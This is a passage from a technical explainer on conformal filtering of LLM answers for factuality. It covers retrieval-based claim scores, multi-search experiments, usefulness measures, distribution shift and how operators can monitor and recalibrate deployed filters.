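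In the published examples, which use a 90% target, the filter mostly removes background. When asked for the Greek goddess of spring growth, GPT-4 named Persephone and added that Hades had abducted her and that her yearly return stood for the rebirth of plants. The filter kept her name and her title as queen of the underworld and deleted the rest. The result was worse for a list of *Fast & Furious* actors, which shrank from 20 names to 14. The filtered text still includes the claim that the list covers the whole franchise, so a reader would probably take it as complete.

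### Supported is not the same as true

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching a collection of documents before they answer. Studies of these systems usually count a claim as correct if the documents or a reference answer support it. If a web page gives the wrong release year for a film, a claim that repeats the error can therefore be counted as correct, and a claim with the right year as incorrect.

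In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticize earlier methods for conflating factual accuracy with faithfulness to the retrieved evidence, since errors can come from the documents as well as from the model. A 90% guarantee in a retrieval-augmented system covers whether the documents support the claims, so a claim can meet it and still be false if the documents are wrong.

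The documents also supply a claim score. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, compare embeddings of the question x, the claim c and each retrieved document d. Their score is

R(c) = the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all documents d,

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If every product is negative, the score is 0. A claim scores highly if it resembles a document that resembles the question. For example, a claim with similarity 0.8 to a document that has similarity 0.7 to the question scores 0.56.

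This score takes little compute, but it mainly measures whether a claim is on topic. "Mitchell was the 13th pick" and "Mitchell was the 12th pick" probably have almost the same similarity to a page about the draft, although only the first is true.

The filter can also delete a useful claim that scores low. Feng and colleagues' study included a question about how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. One claim in the answer, that there is no exact wait time, scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it. The lack of an exact time is part of the answer to the user's question, though Feng and colleagues consider the claim true but irrelevant and present its deletion as a strength of the score.

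### Questions that need several searches

Some questions require a chain of facts. To find out where the director of *Jaws* was born, a system has to learn that Steven Spielberg directed it and then look up his birthplace. In September 2026, Rehman and Yeh tested conformal filtering on a system that searches up to three times per question. After each search, a language model rewrites the query using the results so far. They used Feng and colleagues' score and required the evidence to support every claim left after filtering.

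The experiment used 60 questions from each of three collections: HotpotQA (multi-step questions), Natural Questions, and TriviaQA (trivia). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered them. Each threshold came from 30 answers, and the results are averages over 100 random splits. Each model also split its own answers into claims and labelled them, so the answers and labels may share mistakes.

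Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the collection. At a 90% target the share rose to between 89% and 91%, and at 95% to between 96% and 97%. The cost was high, particularly at 95%. Each cell in this table gives the result at the 90% target and then at the 95% target:

| Model and questions | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Full support among non-empty answers |
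|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 61% → 22% | 32% → 8% | 87% → 91% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 67% → 32% | 41% → 15% | 84% → 93% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 63% → 51% | 41% → 28% | 85% → 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 52% → 11% | 28% → 5% | 84% → 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32% → 10% | 20% → 4% | 74% → 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78% → 48% | 60% → 31% | 90% → 95% |

Part of the drop between the two targets comes from the small calibration sets, because with 30 answers the 95% threshold is the highest conformity score.

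GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions show how little the headline figure can mean. At the 90% target, 90.2% of its answers counted as fully supported, but 68.0% of them were empty. Only the other 22.2% were answers that a reader could use. Since 32.0% of answers were non-empty, the share of those with full support was

22.2 / 32.0 = 69%.

Out of a thousand questions, the system would leave 680 unanswered, answer 222 with full support and answer 98 with at least one unsupported claim. That makes 69% of its answers fully supported. The table gives 74%, most likely because it averages this share over the 100 splits, so a split with few non-empty answers counts as much as one with many.

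The same calculation at the 95% target gives 63%. The stricter target removed more than two thirds of the remaining answers and did not make the others more reliable. The decline from 69% to 63% may be chance, since a tenth of 60 questions is only six. But the share of surviving claims with support also fell, from 87% at the 80% target to 82% at the 95% target. The highest-scoring claims in these answers were not the most reliable, which a score based on topic could easily cause. The score worked on TriviaQA, where the share rose from 90% to 97% for the same model.

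Rehman and Yeh also ran Llama on HotpotQA with a single search instead of several. At the 90% target, 61% of answers were non-empty in both cases, but the filter kept 41% of claims with a single search and 32% with several. They do not draw a general conclusion from this one comparison.

### Agents that choose their own searches

In a second study, from October 2026, Rehman and Yeh let the model decide after each search whether to stop or search again, and what to search for. The limit was again three searches. They tested GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same three collections.

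The score now uses each document's similarity to the query that first found it, which may not be the user's question. A page about Spielberg's childhood has little in common with a question about *Jaws*, but it closely matches the follow-up query "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" If its similarity is 0.4 to the question and 0.8 to the follow-up query, a claim with similarity 0.8 to the page scores 0.64 instead of 0.32. This should help the filter keep the last step of a chain, although the study did not compare the two versions of the score.

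Rehman and Yeh also report unfiltered results, which let us work out what happened to good and bad answers at the 90% target. The figures after filtering are products of averages, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Model and questions | Fully supported, before → after | With an unsupported claim, before → after | Empty after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% → 71% | 19% → 9% | 20% |
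| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% → 43% | 35% → 8% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% → 67% | 15% → 8% | 26% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 71% → 68% | 29% → 9% | 22% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 65% → 42% | 35% → 9% | 49% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 67% → 64% | 33% → 10% | 27% |

On TriviaQA, filtering reduced the share of Llama's answers with an unsupported claim by 23 percentage points and the share of usable, fully supported answers by only 3. For GPT-6 Luna, filtering lost almost three supported answers for every faulty one it avoided.

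The likely reason is the length of the answers. GPT-6 Luna's surviving answers to trivia questions kept about 94% of their claims on average, so the filter mostly kept an answer whole or deleted all of it. Llama's kept about 76%, so the filter often trimmed them. Only trimming can turn a faulty answer into a supported one, because deleting a short answer leaves nothing. GPT-6 Luna also had fewer faulty answers to fix, although the two models' starting points are not strictly comparable because each model evaluated its own claims.

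The filter removed few claims when the target was lower than the model's own success rate. GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered TriviaQA answers were fully supported 85% of the time, and at an 80% target the filter kept 98% of the claims.

### Biographies and medical questions with documents

The same effect probably explains much of the most striking result from Feng and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote biographies using retrieved documents, and at an 85% target their filter deleted only 8.9% of the claims. A filter that used the model's own confidence, without documents, deleted 86.8%. Retrieved documents reduce the number of mistakes to filter out, which Feng and colleagues give as the reason their filter could often keep essentially all the claims at lower targets. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the document-based score and how much comes from having fewer mistakes.

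It also fits poorly with the results in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, where every scorer kept few true claims in biographies at strict targets, even with the person's Wikipedia page. That study used different writer models and targets, and its claim labeller, gpt-5-nano, was strict.

Feng and colleagues also tested guarantees for particular groups of questions. Cherian and colleagues recompute the threshold for every question, which takes a new regression each time. Feng and colleagues considered this close to impractical, so they calibrated one threshold per group. The groups were two sets of Wikipedia questions and the five parts of a medical benchmark, and the system was given each new question's group.

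Both filters came close to the target in every medical group, though the one without documents varied more and fell slightly short in one group at targets below 80%. With separate thresholds, the document-based filter again deleted far fewer claims. But a filter that is equally reliable across groups can still leave some groups with much less content. In Rehman and Yeh's October study, which also calibrated each collection separately, a 95% target left 51% of GPT-6 Luna's trivia answers non-empty but only 17% of its answers to search queries.

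### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

A looser target keeps more text. *CiteGuard* (2026) describes a filter for document-based systems that limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. For each claim, it calculates a p-value, which measures how often an unsupported claim would score at least as high. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from fields such as genetics, where researchers run thousands of tests at once:

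1. Sort the m claims by p-value, lowest first.
2. Compare the kth p-value with αk/m.
3. Find the last claim in the list whose p-value is at or below its limit, and keep it and every claim before it.

With five claims and α = 0.1, the p-value limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, from the strongest claim to the weakest. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, the filter keeps the first three claims. It would remove a claim with a p-value of 0.05 if that claim were the strongest of the five, because its limit would then be 0.02. Strong claims therefore make it easier for the others to survive.

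On Natural Questions and the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, the filter cut the share of unsupported claims from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. Rehman and Yeh's filters kept far less at a 90% target, but they had to make the whole answer free of unsupported claims. Limiting only the share of unsupported claims suits a reader who will check the citations, but it is a poor fit for someone who asks one question and acts on the reply, because the claim they rely on may be unsupported.

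### Measuring whether an answer is still useful

Retention counts every claim equally, so it cannot show whether the remaining claims still answer the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes four measures to report alongside the factuality rate. Suppose a system responds to ten questions, and before filtering, eight responses contain enough correct information to answer the question. After filtering, four responses are empty, five contain only true claims, and one contains a false claim. Three of the ten still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

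| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality rate, which the guarantee covers | (4 + 5) / 10 | 90% |
| Non-empty rate | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Correctness among non-empty answers | 5 / 6 | 83% |
| Sufficient correctness | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | 3 / 8 | 38% |

The system meets a 90% target and answers three out of ten questions. Sufficient correctness detects a failure that the first three measures do not. For example, if the question were where the Beatles gave their final live performance, a filtered answer that gave the date but not the rooftop would be non-empty and true, but it would not answer the question.

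A language model, gpt-5-nano in this study, decides whether an answer is sufficient by comparing it with the question and a reference text, under instructions to ignore outside knowledge. The judgement is fairly clear for a search query with a short answer but much vaguer for a biography request, where the one-sentence version of Zelma Wilson's life might or might not count as sufficient.

The conditional version counts only the questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient. The researchers report that it consistently matches or exceeds plain sufficient correctness, and they take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But their formulas guarantee this result, because both measures have the same numerator and the conditional one has a denominator that is never larger. The value of the conditional measure is informative, but the gap between the two reflects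 only how often the unfiltered answer was insufficient.

The researchers conclude that filtered answers are often not useful at strict factuality targets, because many are empty. An empty answer is always a loss in their experiments, since the reference text contained the information needed to answer. In a real search system, the documents sometimes lack the answer, and then an empty reply may be best.

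Better documents can help more than a better filter, because a filter can only delete claims, not add facts the model left out. Before any filtering, giving the model a reference text consistently raised sufficient correctness, most of all on biographies and search queries. On biographies of little-known people, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B with the person's Wikipedia page did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two leading models of 2025.

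### When a shorter answer is better than none

A shortened answer is clearly worth returning if the claim that answers the question survives. It can also be worth returning without that claim if it tells the reader something that wasn't in the question. For example, if the question is where the director of *Jaws* was born, the filter might delete the birthplace but keep the claim that Spielberg directed the film. The reader can then look up the rest in seconds. If only the claim that *Jaws* is a film survives, "I could not confirm this" is better, because it is shorter and doesn't look like an answer.

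Reliability matters too. If p is the chance that a non-empty answer is fully supported, and a faulty answer does c times as much harm as a good one does good, then showing the answer is better than showing nothing when

c < p / (1 − p).

For GPT-4o-mini's non-empty answers to search queries, p was 69%, so c must be below about 2.2. That limit may be acceptable for trivia but not for a question about medicines. At p = 95%, c can be as high as 19. The operator should calculate p from the non-empty answers only, because the 90% in the guarantee includes empty ones.

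After filtering, a language model can check whether the surviving claims answer the question or at least bring the reader closer to an answer. If they do neither, the system returns a refusal. This step cannot break the guarantee, because a refusal counts as correct. But it lowers the non-empty rate and may remove good answers by mistake, so the operator should include it when measuring how much content survives.

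A system that retrieves documents can still link to them when it refuses to answer, as long as it makes clear that the guarantee does not cover them. For questions that ask for a list, such as the cast of *Fast & Furious*, a partial list is usually better than none, but only if it is marked as incomplete.

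## When the guarantee fails in use and how to notice

A threshold fits the system that the operator calibrated. If the system or its users change, new answers may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration answers, and a filter sold as 90% reliable can fall well below that. Six things have to stay the same:

| What must stay the same | Example of a change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | users start asking about a new drug | the model may make more mistakes |
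| Generating model and its settings | the provider releases an update | different mistakes, with different scores |
| Splitter | a new version writes shorter claims | more claims per answer, so more chances for a false one to pass |
| Scorer | the operator edits the scoring prompt | scores move, but τ doesn't |
| Labeller | a program replaces a person | the 90% refers to a different standard |
| Reference | doctors revise a guideline | claims labelled correct are now wrong |

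One update can change several of these at once. Rehman and Yeh, for example, had one model write, split and label the answers. They fixed GPT-4o-mini to its version of July 18, 2024, so that others could reproduce the results. An operator who always uses the provider's latest version is not protected from such updates.

None of the experiments below isolated the effect of changing the splitter, the labeller or the reference, so the evidence mainly concerns the model, its settings and the questions.

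### A different model or different settings

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tests the effect of calibrating on another model's text. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and scored the claims. The researchers set one threshold with 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto, and another with 50 of Qwen3-4B's answers. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers fell below the target for several scores, especially at strict targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment scores still met the target but kept far fewer true claims. These scores were less reliable when Meta's Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen3-4B, so an operator can't assume they will still meet the target after a change of model.

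A modest increase in mistakes is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers contain a false claim that scores above the threshold τ. If the new model writes twice as many such claims, the share rises to about 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

However, the experiment changed the labeller as well as the model. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the others, so a stricter labeller may account for part of the drop. A threshold set on 50 answers also varies by about 4 percentage points at a 90% target. But an operator who borrows someone else's labelled data would face the same mixture of changes.

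Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and questions the same and changed only how the models ran. They varied numerical precision, which operators lower to save memory, and temperature, which in this study rescales the probabilities of the answer options. Eight small open models answered multiple-choice and classification questions, and conformal prediction returned a set of options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with thresholds from each of twelve combinations of settings:

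| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The low temperature explains much of the loss. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two probabilities. If the model gives the right option 20% and a wrong one 80%, the ratio of 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 16, and the right option drops to 6%. A 15% threshold that previously included the right option would now exclude it. The averages combine differences in precision and temperature, so they don't show the effect of precision alone.

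Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test claim filters, but a claim score based on the probability of the letter T would change in the same way. A false claim's score would rise from 0.80 to 0.94 and pass a threshold of 0.9. Resampling scores would probably rise too, because a model's repeated answers are more alike at a low temperature.

For cases where the operator can't tell which settings produced an answer, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each combination of settings separately and using the most cautious threshold, which for a claim filter is the highest τ. The guarantee then holds for every combination, but under most of them the filter deletes more claims than necessary.

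### Harder questions

Noh and colleagues simulated a service whose users start asking harder questions. They ranked medical answers by average resampling score, put more of the high-scoring ones in the calibration set and more of the low-scoring ones in the test set. They then ran their own method, MACI, with and without a correction called reweighting:

| Target | Risk group | Error-free, uncorrected | Error-free, reweighted | Claims kept, uncorrected | Claims kept, reweighted |
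|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 68% | 76% | 83% | 72% |
| 80% | Medium | 65% | 84% | 77% | 56% |
| 80% | High | 77% | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| 90% | Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| 90% | Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| 90% | High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

With reweighting, two of the three groups fell short of the 80% target, and the high-risk group did slightly worse than before. Reweighting worked better at 90%, but the filter kept half as many claims in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe retention as comparable.

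Reweighting gives more influence to the calibration answers that resemble the new questions. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration answers are about common subjects and 20 are about rare ones, but half of the new questions are about rare subjects. Each answer's weight is its group's share of the new questions divided by its group's share of the calibration answers, so a common-subject answer gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a rare-subject answer gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

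Without weights, a 90% target lets 9 of the 100 calibration answers fail. If all nine are among the 20 answers about rare subjects, 45% of that group fails. Once half the questions are about rare subjects, at least 22.5% of all answers then fail. With weights, at most three of the 20 rare-subject answers can fail, or 15%.

Real questions rarely fall into two neat groups, so the weights have to be estimated. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this without any labels for the new questions:

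1. Convert the old and new questions into embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones.
3. For each calibration question, divide the estimated probability that it is new by the probability that it is old. If the two sets differ in size, multiply by the number of old questions over the number of new ones.
4. Use the results as weights, and add one extra weight, equal to the largest of them, for the unseen answer.
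5. Set the threshold so that the weights of the failing answers, plus the extra weight, make up at most a share α of the total.

One study used exam questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 ordered pairs. For several of the 16 models, the ordinary method fell short of its 90% target in more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median across pairs for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but some pairs still missed the target.

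The correction depends on a good estimate of the shift. The embeddings have to capture the differences that matter, and the classifier needs a large enough batch of new questions. Even then, the model may be less reliable on the new subject in ways that the old questions don't reveal, so the guarantee is 90% minus a gap that nobody can measure without labels for the new questions.

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful data. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, the 100 answers have an effective sample size of 64. If the calibration set had no rare-subject answers, reweighting could not make up for their absence. Reweighting also assumes that only the questions have changed, so it cannot correct for a new model.

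### False claims that look true

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* also replaces some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. gpt-5-nano altered each claim, judged whether a language model might make that mistake, and tried again if not. One example in the prompt replaces the Eiffel Tower's designer, Gustave Eiffel, with Stephen Sauvestre. Sauvestre was an architect who worked on the tower's design, so a few of the altered claims may count as false only because the reference leaves something out.

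They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the proportion rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. To see why so few replacements matter, suppose that an answer has ten true claims, that each has a 10% chance of replacement, and that one replacement in five scores above τ. Then

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)¹⁰ = 18%

of answers gain a false claim that the filter keeps, in addition to the mistakes they already contained.

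The researchers then also added false claims to the calibration answers, while keeping 25% in the test answers. With 10% in calibration, the filter still missed its target. With 25%, it met the target, but many more answers were left empty, most of all in mathematics. The scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones, so the higher threshold deleted both.

This is a harsher test than ordinary use, since the procedure chose claims because they were convincing. It is closer to what might happen if misleading pages entered the collection that a system searches. Calibrating for that in advance requires guessing how common such claims will be, and if the guess is high, every user loses part of their answer.

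### Monitoring a system in use

Some changes are detectable without labels. In Noh and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier could tell calibration answers from test answers using only question length, answer length, and the mean and spread of the resampling scores. Given one answer from each set, it identified which was which 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could compare recent answers with the calibration answers this way every week.

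A test that runs continuously can react sooner. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a running measure of evidence against exchangeability and recommends retraining the model once the measure passes a threshold such as 100. If the measure starts at 1 and the data remain exchangeable, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In one experiment, the data for a wine-quality model changed from white wines to red.

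The comparison should use a fixed set of old scores. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if new scores are added to the set, those from after a change gradually make later ones look normal, which weakens the evidence of the change.

Tests without labels can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as users writing longer questions. They can also miss a harmful change, such as a fact becoming outdated, because a model that confidently repeats the old fact gets the same high scores as before.

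Checking some answers for correctness avoids both problems but takes labour. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few reliable labels with many from a language model. Suppose the language model finds errors in 8% of 1,500 answers. On another 100 answers, people find errors in 14 and the language model in 9. The language model's rate on those 100 is 5 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 5%, or 13%.

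One test used a small question-answering model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and fifteen without. The average error rate since the start passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 using true labels alone, so adding labels from the labeller model helped only a little. With GPT-4.1, a better labeller, the alarm came at about step 450.

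Part of the delay comes from averaging over the system's whole history. If the failure rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 answers at 10%, the average takes another 250 answers to reach 12%. An operator can notice sudden changes sooner by also tracking the failure rate over recent answers alone.

A system can adjust τ after every checked answer instead of waiting for an alarm. With α = 0.1, it might raise τ by 0.009 after a failure and lower it by 0.001 after a pass, so the adjustments balance when one answer in ten fails. This requires accurate feedback. If the checks are user complaints and users notice only half of the errors, the system settles at a true failure rate of 20%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) proposes ignoring feedback when τ is outside the range of possible scores, where the right adjustment is already known. This stops τ from drifting without limit,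 but within the range the method still uses uncorrected feedback.

### A checklist for judging a deployed system

The operator should be able to show a record of:

- the exact version of every model, with its temperature and precision
- the prompts for splitting, scoring and labelling
- the date of the reference and of any document collection that the system searches
- the number of claims per answer, and how often splitting fails
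- the spread of claim scores, and the share of claims above τ
- the non-empty rate
- the share of questions in each important group
- the results of regular checks on filtered answers, by the labeller used in calibration

Most of these measurements need no labels, and software can compare them with their values at calibration. A drop in the share of non-empty answers deserves attention even if the pass rate stays at 90%, because empty answers count as passes.

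For the regular checks, the number of answers depends on the size of the drop that the operator wants to notice. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses a normal approximation for this kind of problem. Suppose we want to notice a fall from 90% to 80% four times out of five, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.842 and 1.645, so the number of answers is

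n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² = 69.

A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 250. The exact odds are slightly worse than the approximation, because failures come in whole numbers:

| Answers checked | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at 90% | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 failures | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 failures | 4% | 87% |
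| 200 | 28 failures | 4% | 99% |

A random sample of about 100 answers is a reasonable check. The labeller reads only the claims the filter kept, which comes to about 120 if 40% of the answers are non-empty after filtering and keep three claims each. Each group with its own guarantee needs a separate sample.

An alarm means the pass rate is probably below 90%, but not necessarily that something has changed, because a threshold set on a small calibration set may have been too low from the start. Repeating the check also adds false alarms. With twelve monthly checks of 100 answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%, so it is sensible to respond to a first alarm by checking another 100 answers and using a stricter threshold in the meantime.

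A known change to the system should lead to recalibration before release, without waiting for an alarm. Some of the earlier work is usually still valid:

| What changed | Still usable | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model or its settings | questions | answers, claims, scores, labels |
| Splitter | questions, answers | claims, scores, labels |
| Scorer | answers, claims, labels | scores |
| Labeller or reference | answers, claims, scores | labels |
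| Mix of questions | labelled answers to the kinds of question that users still ask | new labelled answers to the other kinds |

Calibrating a new scorer takes little work only if every claim in the old answers has a label. If the labeller stopped at the highest-scoring false claim, the new scorer may rank unlabelled claims at the top, and somebody has to label those before calibrating.
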